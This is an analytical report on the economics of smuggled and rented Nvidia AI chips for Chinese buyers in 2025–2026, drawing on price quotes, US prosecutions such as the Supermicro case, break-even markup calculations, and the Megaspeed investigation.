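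Demand was growing very fast in the same weeks. The Chinese AI companies MiniMax and Zhipu, and Alibaba's Qwen, each reported that their models processed six or seven times as much text in February and March as in December, according to a Morgan Stanley note cited by Reuters. Chinese companies wanted the B300 because it produces text more cheaply than older chips. Either change could have pushed up the price by April, and prices alone can't separate their effects.

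By June, traders were citing several other causes. Investigators in Taiwan and Malaysia were looking into re-exports, and middlemen faced more risk on routes they had used for years. Beijing was also restricting legal imports. World Journal's *Nvidia AI晶片在中國黑市價格翻倍 B300飆到800萬人民幣 需求仍強勁* reports traders' view that controls on H200 imports had made the shortage much worse. No approved H200s had reached China by then, so Chinese customs was blocking chips that buyers expected but had not yet received. Some of those buyers presumably returned to smugglers.

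The price rose fastest over the summer, from a little over 8 million yuan in June to more than 17 million in early October. Nvidia was tightening its own checks. These included an on-site inspection for orders of eight servers or more, according to Taiwanese prosecutors cited by Caijing. Nvidia also cut the number of Asian companies allowed to buy its AI chips by more than half during 2026, according to TechRadar. ServerNews reports that the volume smuggled into China fell as a result.

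But Leiphone reported in August that a technology company in eastern China was trying to buy possibly more than 10,000 B300 servers at the same time, and that it had told some suppliers to serve it first and limit their sales to a rival. That would be four or five times the number of servers that the whole gray market's sales in three months of 2025 would have bought, which was about 2,200. An order of that size could have raised prices sharply even if no smuggler had been caught.

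The November rule on rented capacity explains much less of the rise than its timing suggests, because around four-fifths of the year's increase came before BIS announced it on November 16. By then the price had already gone from 4 million to about 18.5 million yuan. Resellers told the South China Morning Post that the price had been steady at 22 million for some weeks, so the rule doesn't seem to have caused a new jump in the two weeks after it. It may still have raised prices beforehand, if sellers saw it coming. In late November, Nvidia also asked its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, which might take months to affect prices. One trader told the New York Post that the current supply would last two or three months and that a server could cost $4.5 million within two months, according to World Journal's *中國網紅秀Nvidia禁售伺服器 喊價300萬元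 比美國貴5倍*.

Worldwide causes can explain only a small part of the increase, and the rest was specific to China or to the border. Memory costs were rising everywhere in 2026, but the US price of a B300 server rose about 20 percent in the year that the Chinese price rose more than fivefold. In November, thousands of B300s were offered for resale outside China while dealers in Shenzhen were running out.

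Speculation probably raised prices too. Caijing found gold dealers, former Bitcoin miners, restaurant owners and a beauty salon owner trying to broker B300 sales, many with little idea of what they were selling. Anyone who expects the price of a server to rise by a million yuan in a month has a good reason to hold on to it. The brokers' fees were small by comparison. The man who waited at the hotel hoped to earn about $5,000 per machine, or 0.2 percent of the October price, so most of the markup must have gone to whoever controlled the servers.

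Wu, the seller in Huaqiangbei, told the Washington Post that the price would rise if the US government or Nvidia restricted supply further, but that past a certain point demand would become very low. The flat price in late November may mean that the market was near that point, or only that there was little left to sell.

### Older chips and small buyers

Buyers who could not find or afford a B300 bought older hardware, which also rose in price. Servers built on the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, cost about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 and as much as 600,000 yuan by June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, which summarizes the Financial Times. The article converts 600,000 yuan to both $82,000 and $67,000, but at June's exchange rate it was about $88,000.

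The A100's price tripled while the B300's doubled. In late 2025 an A100 server sold for about $28,000, not much more than the $22,500 that the Journal's sellers asked for a single A100 in 2024. The chip had been losing value, as chips normally do, until the shortage reversed the decline. By December, one Shenzhen reseller said his B300s had long been out of stock and that the H200, H100 and A100 were the best he could offer.

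The RTX 6000 Pro, a Blackwell workstation card that US rules also keep out of China, rose from about 50,000 yuan (roughly $7,400) at the start of 2026 to as much as 130,000 yuan (roughly $19,000) by June. Thubron attributes its popularity with AI startups to its 96 gigabytes of memory. Some Chinese companies were also modifying gaming chips to run AI models. These figures are price increases over a few months, not premiums over a US price. They show that developers in China could not avoid the shortage by settling for weaker chips.

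Universities make up a much smaller part of the market. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that studies illicit networks, searched Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026. It found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips worth $1.7 million. Uncredentialed companies supplied the chips, usually as one item in a contract worth millions of dollars. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defense industry.

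The average is about $30,400 a chip, close to the $32,400 that sellers asked for an H100 in 2024. It is a poor measure of the premium because the total mixes different chips and the value assigned to a chip within a larger contract can be somewhat arbitrary. C4ADS counted only the chips that the records name, so the real number is almost certainly higher. Still, these institutions seem to have had no trouble getting a few dozen chips during months when B300 servers cost around 4 million yuan, though a laboratory that needs eight chips is in a very different position from a company that needs 80,000.

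### Support, repairs and broken contracts

The price doesn't include support from Nvidia, although dealers were advertising testing and after-sales support with their B200 servers in 2025. Nvidia told Reuters that it provides no service or support for diverted systems, and it told the Financial Times that building data centers from smuggled chips was a "dead-end".

Nobody seems to have published failure rates for smuggled servers, so the cost of losing support is hard to estimate. If one server in ten failed beyond repair during its useful life, each working server would cost about 11 percent more. That is minor next to a 400 percent premium, but the owner would also have to pay the gray-market price for each replacement. A Chinese company would pay $3 million to replace a server that an American company could replace for $600,000, or for nothing under warranty.

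Buyers also risk never receiving the server. Customs officers may seize it in a third country, or the seller may take a better offer. The September contract set a penalty of 5 percent for late delivery and 30 percent for selling the goods to someone else, but prices were rising too fast for either penalty to hold a seller to the deal. Caijing's broker gave the example of a server sold in advance for 7 million yuan and worth more than 13 million on arrival. The seller could break the contract, pay a 2.1 million yuan penalty, and still make almost 4 million more. He believed that most servers available for immediate delivery were on the market because a seller had broken a contract in this way.

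Some sellers attached conditions. One owner in Shenzhen would sell his only B300 server in stock only if the buyer also signed for eight more to be delivered later, even though sellers in this market often defaulted.

The premium may not last as long as the server. In November, President Trump suggested that Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China within two or three years, once newer generations were out. The Chinese price would then presumably drop toward the US one, and someone who had paid $3 million would lose most of the $2.4 million premium. Such a buyer should therefore spread the premium over those two or three years. Over two and a half years, a 100-day training run would account for about 11 percent of it, compared with 7 percent over the four-year life assumed for an ordinary chip.

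## The Supermicro case and other prosecutions

Dealers' quotes come from the Chinese end of the trade, while American court papers describe how middlemen buy servers from US suppliers and send them abroad. The court papers give a better idea of what the servers cost, how many were stopped by agents and what punishment the middlemen face. Most of the prosecutors' claims are still allegations.

### $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers

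In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with Supermicro: Wally Liaw, a co-founder, senior vice president and board member; Steven Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a contractor who worked as a broker. According to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), prosecutors allege that from about 2024 the three men arranged the sale of at least $2.5 billion of servers containing H100, H200 and B200 chips to a Southeast Asian company identified only as Company-1. Company-1 was a pass-through company, and brokers working with the defendants allegedly sent servers on to China.

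The $2.5 billion covers everything Company-1 bought. Prosecutors give a figure for servers that reached China only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they say more than $510 million worth went there. Epoch AI notes that they also claim most of Company-1's orders ended up in China, so it assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth reached the country in total.

Epoch AI estimates that $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, with the computing power of 141,000 H100s. That is about 85 percent of what the reference run needs. At the same average price per chip, the servers allegedly diverted in those few weeks of 2025 held about 16,000 chips, with the computing power of 29,000 H100s.

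Neither Nonpro Archive nor the press coverage reports what the Chinese buyers paid or what the brokers earned. Supermicro presumably charged Company-1 its ordinary price, in which case any premium arose later in the chain. If buyers in China paid 30 to 50 percent more, a typical premium in 2024 and mid-2025, the $510 million of servers would have brought in an extra $150 million to $255 million for Company-1, the brokers and the shippers to share.

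Supermicro's compliance team seems to have noticed the problem. As Company-1's purchases grew, the team put holds on shipments and started audits. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang had the holds removed and undermined the audits. In December 2025, the Commerce Department inspected servers that Company-1 was supposedly storing, but prosecutors say the real ones had already gone to China.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. A judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, and his trial will start in March 2027, according to Rubenfeld (2026), *Supermicro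 co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*. Chang remains a fugitive. The original charges carried up to 20 years in prison for the export control conspiracy and up to five years for each of two other conspiracies, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*.

Supermicro is not a defendant. In *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), the company said the alleged conduct violated its policies. According to Fortune (2026), Supermicro fired some employees after an internal investigation and has received subpoenas from a grand jury and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

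### Hao Global, ALX Solutions, Janford Realtor and Earthmade

Four other American cases are smaller, but two of them contain better price evidence.

| Company | Goods | Stated value | Stopped | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, Texas | H100s and H200s | $160.8M bought or sought | about $100M | Owner and company pleaded guilty, October 2025 |
| ALX Solutions, California | about 1,600 H100s | tens of millions of dollars | not given | Two people charged, August 2025 |
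| Janford Realtor, Florida | A100s, H100s and H200s | over $3.8M in wire transfers | two of four exports | Four people indicted |
| Earthmade Computer, California | A100 and H100 servers, among others | over $300M | not given | Owner arrested, October 2026 |

Hao Global is the only one of the four with convictions. Its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, had left the company inactive for years. Between October 2024 and May 2025, he bought or tried to buy $160.8 million of chips from a supplier in North Carolina and paid $53 million, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China. Epoch AI, citing the plea deal, counts 1,776 H100s, which works out to about $28,000 a chip.

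More than $50 million in wire transfers to Hsu and his company originated in China, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. This total is close to the $53 million he paid the supplier, so the buyers seem to have funded the purchases in advance, and Hsu probably had little of his own money at stake. The transfers also leave little apparent room for his fee, which he may have received another way. He faced up to 10 years in prison, and his company faced a fine of up to twice its gross gain. The court set his sentencing for February 2026.

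Prosecutors say they kept about $100 million more in chips from leaving the country, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Hsu had paid only $53 million in total, so he must not yet have paid for most of those chips.

The loss was larger in a linked case. In May 2025, agents detained goods worth about $30.3 million at a New Jersey warehouse, including 91 baseboards with eight H200s each. According to *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a sworn statement by a BIS special agent, the people trying to export the goods thought an undercover agent had stolen them. They sent inspectors to check the boxes, then paid him $1 million to return the goods. The government kept the goods, so the owners lost the whole shipment and the $1 million, which was about 3 percent of the shipment's value. Prosecutors have charged two men,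 Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, who face up to 20 and 10 years in prison, respectively. The charges are allegations.

The Earthmade case includes a documented purchase price. The company's owner, Greg Lui, was arrested on October 1, 2026, and the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) describes a three-count indictment. One January 2024 purchase order was for 27 servers with H100s at about $7.6 million. A co-conspirator allegedly later told a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026).

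The order works out to $282,000 per server, which fits the official price range for that period. If Earthmade's 27 servers resold for as much as those in the three large orders of 2024 ($383,000 to $412,000 each), the premium would have been 36 to 46 percent, leaving the middlemen about $2.7 million to $3.5 million to divide. The purchase price comes from a court document, but the resale prices come from brokers who described other orders to journalists.

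Prosecutors also say that Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysia-based shipping companies between January and October 2024. The payments show the scale of the business, but calculating its profit would also require the cost of the goods. Lui has not been convicted. He faces up to 20 years in prison on the export conspiracy charge, 20 on the money laundering charge and 10 on the smuggling charge, according to Hindustan Times' *Greg Lui DOJ charges*.

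Less is known about the other two cases. Prosecutors allege that two Chinese nationals used ALX Solutions to export chips without a license from October 2022 to July 2025, according to Al Jazeera's *US charges Chinese nationals with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*. The figure of 1,600 H100s comes from Epoch AI. Janford Realtor never sold any real estate, and prosecutors say its owners set it up to conceal chip exports, according to Fox Business' *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs*. It allegedly sent 400 A100s to China in two shipments. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, which contained ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and 50 separate H200s, according to *Tech company CTO and others indicted for exporting Nvidia chips to China*.

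AllMind, an automated news summary and therefore a weak source, reports that Janford received more than $3.8 million in funding by wire transfer. If Janford spent all of it on the 400 A100s, they cost about $9,500 each, close to the ordinary price of $10,000.

### The markup needed to cover lost shipments

Suppose a seller buys N servers at a cost of c each and loses a share q of them before delivery. The seller has (1 − q)N servers left to sell, and needs a price p that covers the cost of all N:

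p × (1 − q)N = cN

p = c ÷ (1 − q)

break-even markup = p ÷ c − 1 = 1 ÷ (1 − q) − 1

If agents seize 20 of every 100 servers, the seller has to recover the cost of all 100 from the other 80, so each must sell for 1.25 times its cost, a markup of 25 percent. If agents seize half, the markup is 100 percent. The markup rises faster than the loss rate because each seizure adds to the costs the seller has to recover and leaves fewer servers to sell.

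The formula can also be reversed to find the loss rate that a given markup covers. A seller who charges a markup of m breaks even after losing m ÷ (1 + m) of the goods. At the 30 percent premium that CNAS found for 2024, sellers would have broken even after losing 23 percent of their servers. At the 14 percent premium on B300s in late 2025, the break-even loss was 12 percent. Sellers also had to pay for shipping and expected a profit, so the losses they planned for must have been smaller.

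### Detecting a scheme and stopping a shipment

Only goods that fail to arrive count toward q. If investigators discover in 2026 that a company smuggled 1,000 servers in 2024, the buyer still has the servers, though the middlemen may go to prison, which affects what later middlemen charge. If agents instead seize the same servers in transit, the buyer never gets them and somebody loses about $300 million.

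In most of these cases, investigators detected the scheme after the chips had shipped. According to The Indian Express, the Supermicro scheme began around October 2023, more than two years before anyone was charged. The purchases in the Earthmade case date from 2023 and 2024. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) cite the ALX and Earthmade cases in *5G CATS* and note that investigators reconstructed the shipments from records months or years later. Epoch AI writes that "detection is easier than interception" because catching a repeat offender once also reveals the earlier transactions.

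Epoch AI's median assumption is that authorities and journalists have detected 25 percent of diverted computing power. That figure can't be used as q, the share of chips lost before delivery, because most of the detected chips had already reached their buyers. Using it as q would give a break-even markup of 33 percent, which is close to the 30 percent premium of 2024 only by coincidence.

The cases allow a rough estimate of q, the loss rate. The goods that allegedly got through include $510 million in the Supermicro case, $300 million for Earthmade, $50 million for Hao Global and perhaps $40 million for ALX, about $900 million in total. Agents seized over $50 million in chips and cash in the Hao Global investigation, which included the New Jersey shipment. Janford's stopped shipments would add only a few million. The loss rate is therefore about 5 percent, and the break-even markup is below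 6 percent.

This estimate is biased upward because it leaves out smugglers who were never caught, who probably lost less. It is also biased downward because it leaves out seizures by other countries and goods that agents stopped without announcing it. The cases are mostly from 2024 and 2025, and the loss rate probably rose in 2026 as enforcement tightened. Taiwan, for example, has indicted nine people over B300 smuggling, according to Tom's Hardware.

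Better technology might let authorities disable chips after they arrive. Rajaraman and colleagues propose building a 5G radio into the chip package, so that a chip stops working unless it can verify that it is near an approved site. They have tested the idea only in simulation, and it would not affect chips already in China.

### The payment for prison

A middleman also wants to be paid for the risk of going to prison. One way to estimate that payment is to multiply the chance of prison by the length of the sentence and by the sum the person would accept for each year inside. No court paper gives these numbers, so this example uses invented ones. If five people are involved in an order, and each has a 10 percent chance of spending five years in prison and wants $2 million for each year, the payment comes to $1 million a person, or $5 million for the order.

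The seller has to recover the $5 million from the servers that arrive, in addition to their cost:

| Order | Prison payment as share of cost | Markup, nothing lost | Markup, 20% lost | Markup, 50% lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 servers, $7.6M | 66% | 66% | 107% | 231% |
| 300 servers, $90M | 6% | 6% | 32% | 111% |
| Servers worth $510M | 1% | 1% | 26% | 102% |

If the risk of prison is the same for every order, paying people to take that risk makes a small order much more expensive but hardly changes the cost of a large one. The risk is probably higher for the largest order, at $510 million, because it involves more people and attracts more attention. But even a payment ten times higher, at $50 million, would add only about 10 percent to the cost of that order.

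Actual middlemen may ask for much less. The small fees of the student courier and the Shenzhen broker are a poor guide, though, because neither man seems to have been breaking the law where he was, so the fees reflect the price of labor more than the risk of prison. People outside the reach of American courts can also charge less than people in California or Texas, which may be one reason so much of the trade runs through other countries.

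### Where the reasoning comes from, and where it fails

The idea that a smuggler's price is a payment for risk comes from research on the drug trade. In *Risks and Prices* (1986), the policy researchers Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman argued that the price of an illegal drug covers the cost of producing and moving it, plus compensation for the risk of arrest, prison, seizure and violence. In their account, enforcement works like a tax that consumers pay. They doubted that more federal enforcement would do much to reduce marijuana or cocaine use, because it targeted importers and large distributors, whose share of the retail price was small.

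The main evidence against the model is that American prices for cocaine and heroin then fell steeply during the 1980s and 1990s, while the number of people in prison for drug offenses rose severalfold. Prices might have fallen even further with less enforcement, and dealers may have become more efficient, but a model that is compatible with both rising and falling prices is hard to test.

The model also assumes that sellers know their risks, at least roughly. Middlemen selling H100s in 2024 had almost no prosecutions to judge by, since prosecutors described the Hao Global convictions of 2025 as the first in an AI chip diversion case. They may have underestimated the danger. A big indictment can change sellers' estimates all at once, which is one explanation for the rise in B300 prices after March 2026.

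Seizures should hurt chip smugglers more than drug traffickers because chips cost more relative to their sale price. Cocaine is cheap to produce compared with its street price, so a trafficker who loses a load can buy another near the source at little expense. A smuggler who loses an H100 server has to spend another $282,000. At 2024 prices, the hardware accounted for around 70 percent of what the Chinese buyer paid, leaving much less room for a risk payment than in the drug trade.

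Scarcity is the most serious problem with applying Reuter and Kleiman's reasoning to the late 2026 prices. Their reasoning works when new sellers can enter the market and compete until the price just covers their costs and risks. When there aren't enough servers, the price rises to whatever the keenest buyers will pay. The B300 sells for $3 million in China and $600,000 elsewhere, so sellers would break even if they lost 80 percent of their shipments. Nothing in the court cases suggests losses near that. If they lost 20 percent, the break-even price would be $750,000, leaving $2.25 million per server for everything else. On 300 servers that is $675 million, far more than a plausible payment for the risk of prison, so most of it must be profit.

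## Megaspeed and large purchases by a regional cloud company

Smuggled servers cost more partly because smugglers charge for the risk. A cloud company in Singapore or Malaysia avoids that charge because it can order servers openly, install them outside China and rent out the computing time. The largest known buyer of this kind is Megaspeed, a Singapore company founded in 2023. According to the Thai news site Thairath, Bloomberg found from Malaysian and Indonesian customs data that Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025. The shipments contained around 136,000 chips, more than half of them Blackwells.

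US officials suspect that some of those chips went on to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and there has been no public finding that it broke the rules, according to NDTV's *Months Before Nvidia Row, US Urged Indonesia To Raid Megaspeed Unit* (2026).

### The owners and the missing chips

Megaspeed began as the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state investors. 7Road sold it to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Megaspeed's founder, Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang. Within about a year she had committed to buying $2 billion of Nvidia chips, according to an October 2025 New York Times investigation summarized in Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. C4ADS traced the company's ownership in 2026 and found a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China.

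If Megaspeed's ultimate parent was Chinese, its suppliers would have needed US licenses for advanced chips even when the servers were going to Malaysia. If not, many of the orders could have been lawful without a license.

Bloomberg reported that Nvidia had cataloged Megaspeed servers and racks holding the equivalent of some 86,000 chips, which leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for. Epoch AI values these 50,000 chips at about $1.7 billion and counts them as 111,000 H100 equivalents. It includes them in its tally of allegedly diverted or missing chips, but its model allows for the possibility that none reached China. Some may have been in warehouses, in transit or at sites that Nvidia did not visit.

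A BIS official who visited a Megaspeed data center in Malaysia in September 2024 saw Nvidia equipment still in its boxes, according to *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic summary of the Times investigation. US officials worried that Megaspeed might ship the equipment elsewhere after the visit, but they had no conclusive proof that any chips had gone to China. In early 2026, Indonesian police searched the company's local arm and found server racks that seemed never to have been unpacked, but no chips, according to a senior Indonesian official cited in The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026). That official, who is unnamed and the only source for this claim, also said investigators believed that much of Megaspeed's hardware had gone to China, possibly by private jet.

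### The investigations in December 2026

The US Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed the same month. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation but has disclosed no charges, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024 over suspected transfer*.

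Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six people. Its police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offenses over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but warned her for giving inaccurate information that played down her role, according to HeadTopics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches*. Singapore has also barred her from returning.

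On November 23, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Suppliers now need a license to send them US-controlled goods, and the department will probably deny applications. One of the six is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a major Megaspeed customer and a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*.

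Megaspeed says its business is lawful and that Alice Huang left in August 2025. It has hired a US law firm to review its compliance and count its chips, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. A published count could settle the question of the 50,000 missing chips. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had no evidence of diversion, and more recently that it was cooperating with congressional investigations.

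### Server prices in Megaspeed's records

Reuters reviewed 110 internal entries from 2024 and 2025, and The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists the largest. The $13.3 billion total is a poor measure of Megaspeed's purchases because it includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions. The individual hardware orders are more useful because they include quantities and prices. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, recorded its largest hardware orders with Aivres Systems, a California server builder with ownership links to the blacklisted Chinese company Inspur.

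| Hardware ordered | Units | Total price | Price per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 servers | 2,362 | $578M | $245,000 |
| H100 servers | 1,088 | $265M | $244,000 |
| H200 servers | 2,248 | $547M | $243,000 |
| H200 servers | 818 | about $199M | $243,000 |
| GB300 Blackwell modules | 249 | $804M | $3.2M |
| The same modules with extra components | 249 | $940M | $3.8M |

If each server held eight chips, Speedmatrix paid 13 to 19 percent less for its H100 servers than the early 2024 official price of $280,000 to $300,000. The discount may only reflect a later purchase or a large order. Either way, Speedmatrix paid no visible premium, whereas Chinese buyers who used brokers in 2024 paid $383,000 to $412,000 for an H100 server.

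At more than $3 million each, the Blackwell modules must be racks. Another entry lists a $1.1 billion supplementary agreement that Apex signed for 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity (a petaflop is a quadrillion operations per second), or exactly 180 petaflops for each of the 249 modules. That is the rated 16-bit speed of a rack with 72 Blackwell chips, so the order covered about 17,900 chips. Including the extra components, Speedmatrix paid about $419,000 for every eight chips, against the $417,000 that Datasection expected to pay for eight B300s in December 2025. The close match is partly luck, because racks and ordinary servers contain different equipment, but again there is no sign of a premium.

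Megaspeed paid ordinary prices because it bought as an ordinary customer. Its suppliers could ship to Malaysia without hiding the servers, so they didn't have to charge extra to cover the risk of seizure. Megaspeed could also choose among suppliers, and outside China it wasn't competing for smuggled servers.

Reuters could not establish which orders were fulfilled, who used all the equipment or whether any required licenses existed. HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*, a compiled version of the main Reuters story, reports that the records do not show hardware reaching China. The records are good evidence of the prices Megaspeed agreed to but weak evidence of what it received.

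### Costs that replace the premium

A developer that gets computing power this way still pays for the intermediary, though the cost appears in leases, deposits and rental fees.

Megaspeed agreed to pay YTL DC South $897 million for 96 megawatts of data center capacity in Malaysia over seven years, or $128 million a year. The contract required a $300 million bank guarantee. A proposed deal with another operator would have cost $781 million for 100 megawatts, and three smaller leases totaled $241 million. Any cloud company has to house its servers, so most of this spending isn't an extra cost, but it becomes one when the space stands empty or the developer already has space at home.

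Megaspeed's customers seem to have paid for much of the hardware in advance. Two entries from March 2025 record refundable deposits from Apex of $2.12 billion for 615 systems and $1.52 billion for 440, or about $3.45 million a system, which is close to the price of a rack. The deposits relate to an agreement that runs until March 2028. At an assumed interest rate of 5 percent, tying up the full $3.64 billion for three years would cost $546 million, or 15 percent of the deposits. A developer that bought its own racks would have tied up similar sums, so not all of that interest is a premium.

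The larger cost is probably the risk of losing the prepayment. Apex prepaid about $4.2 billion to Megaspeed and other companies, and Speedmatrix pledged its entire business as collateral. Speedmatrix had about $2.1 billion in assets at the end of 2024, half the total prepayment, though it may have grown since. A person familiar with the deal told Reuters that such prepayments are common between data center companies and their customers. The collateral looks less useful now that Apex is on the Entity List too, since Apex would presumably need a US license to take over the servers.

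Suppose, hypothetically, that a customer has a 20 percent chance of losing access and would then recover half its deposit, for an expected loss of 10 percent of the deposit. A buyer of a smuggled B300 server in late 2025 would have paid a 14 percent premium, so the two routes may have cost about the same.

A chip loses value while it sits unused. Over a four-year life, each month of delay wastes about 2 percent of the purchase price, or $12 million on the $578 million order. If the 50,000 missing chips were waiting for a data center, a year's wait would have cost about $425 million. Nobody has reported how long the equipment that inspectors saw had been there.

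No source gives Megaspeed's profit on these deals, and the records don't allow a reliable estimate. Apex's $1.1 billion agreement was worth 17 percent more than the $940 million that Speedmatrix agreed to pay for what appear to be the same racks. But Megaspeed would also have had to pay for space, power and staff, and the published details don't give the rental's length. Another Apex agreement covered 2,248 computing modules for $445 million. Speedmatrix ordered the same number of H200 servers for $547 million, so if these are the same machines, the agreement was worth 19 percent less than they cost. This may be because the customer was renting them for only part of their life.

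The Entity List makes new servers and spare parts harder to get, but it may do less to stop chip purchases. HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026) reports criticism from Chris McGuire, a former export control official at the National Security Council, who says the listing has no effect on Megaspeed's ability to buy foreign-made chips because BIS left out the provision that extends US controls to them. Nvidia's own refusal to sell may therefore matter more, although Speedmatrix ordered the 249 racks in July 2025, a month after that refusal. Nvidia told Reuters that it was completing its checks on Aivres and had no plans to sell to it.

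Forming a company costs almost nothing compared with these sums. If registration and an agent's fees came to $5,000 per company, seven companies, the number BIS listed in November, would cost $35,000, about the average price of one of Megaspeed's chips. On the $120 million order that a Chinese appliance company placed through a Malaysian company in 2024, $5,000 would have added 0.004 percent. Convincing a supplier that the company is a real customer costs far more. The appliance company's order was so large that it triggered a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia, according to the broker who arranged it.

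### One buyer compared with many brokers

Megaspeed's imports were worth more than 300 times as much as the gray-market shipments that C4ADS found. Those 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Megaspeed imported 136,000 chips, almost 15 times the roughly 9,200 in the three large H100 orders of 2024. That is close to CNAS's median estimate for all AI chips smuggled into China that year.

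If half of Megaspeed's chips were Blackwells and the rest were H100s or H200s, the total was about 240,000 H100e, well over what the reference run needs. Apex's deposits alone may have covered enough for the run. If all 1,055 systems were 72-chip racks, they would have held about 76,000 chips, or 190,000 H100e. But both deposits relate to amendments of the same agreement, so one may have replaced the other. The larger deposit alone would have covered about 111,000 H100e, two-thirds of what the run needs. A single customer could apparently order on this scale at ordinary prices, which no broker in the 2024 reports offered.

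The weakness of this arrangement is its dependence on one company. A developer that rents from Megaspeed can lose its machines, its deposit and its source of new chips because of one government decision, whereas customers of an arrested broker can try another, and in 2024 there were dozens. The alleged diversion in the Supermicro case had the same weakness because it ran through one pass-through company, which appears to be unrelated to Megaspeed.

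Megaspeed was not cut off immediately, though. Its Indonesian subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026, some of it from a subsidiary of the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte, according to shipping records that Reuters reviewed. Any shipments that arrived after June 2025 did so despite Nvidia's refusal to sell.

Other companies can do the same job. A Malaysian data center known as A201 will open in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars of Nvidia's most advanced servers, and its operator expects to supply a Chinese technology giant. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* attributes these details to a New York Times report. A customer with several such suppliers would lose less if one closed, but each supplier would need its own lease, deposit and servers.

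Buying openly also leaves records. Bloomberg used customs data to add up Megaspeed's imports, and Tom's Hardware reports that US officials had noticed a gap between those imports and the company's disclosed data center capacity. Apex's name appears throughout the internal records. An intermediary may keep a customer's name off the original chip order, but it must keep its own accounts, and Apex could not control who saw them.

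## Rented capacity for Chinese firms, before and after the November 2026 rule

Until November 2026, US export rules appeared to let Chinese companies rent chips anywhere outside China, as Alibaba's subsidiary Apex was doing when it paid Megaspeed billions of dollars in deposits. Because these companies didn't need smugglers, renting should have cost them about what it cost anyone else, and the few published prices are mostly consistent with that. Then BIS began requiring licenses for large rentals, and within weeks rents were rising inside China and falling outside it.

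### Renting abroad before the rule

In October 2023, BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule did not expressly cover a data center that kept the chips and sold computing time on them to such an entity. Chinese demand moved to nearby countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, far above the rank of their economies.

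By November 2025, Alibaba and ByteDance were training models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers, according to a Financial Times report cited by 황 (2026) in *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상*. Some operators depended heavily on one or two tenants. DayOne, a Singapore data center company, earned 69 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from one customer, which Reuters believes is ByteDance. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero (2026) writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that Chinese firms dominate the region's rental market.

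Goldman Sachs analysts, as quoted by Freedom Bunker, estimate that AI work linked to China uses 0.5 to 0.75 gigawatts in Southeast Asia, or 15 to 25 percent of demand at the region's operating data centers. Freedom Bunker's own estimate of what smugglers could earn by moving a tenth of the chips involved implies a total of roughly 270,000 to 390,000 chips, at a little under two kilowatts each. If all of them were Blackwells, they would equal 670,000 to 980,000 H100e, four to six times what the reference run needs. Even if each were only as powerful as an H100, the run would use about 40 to 60 percent of them.

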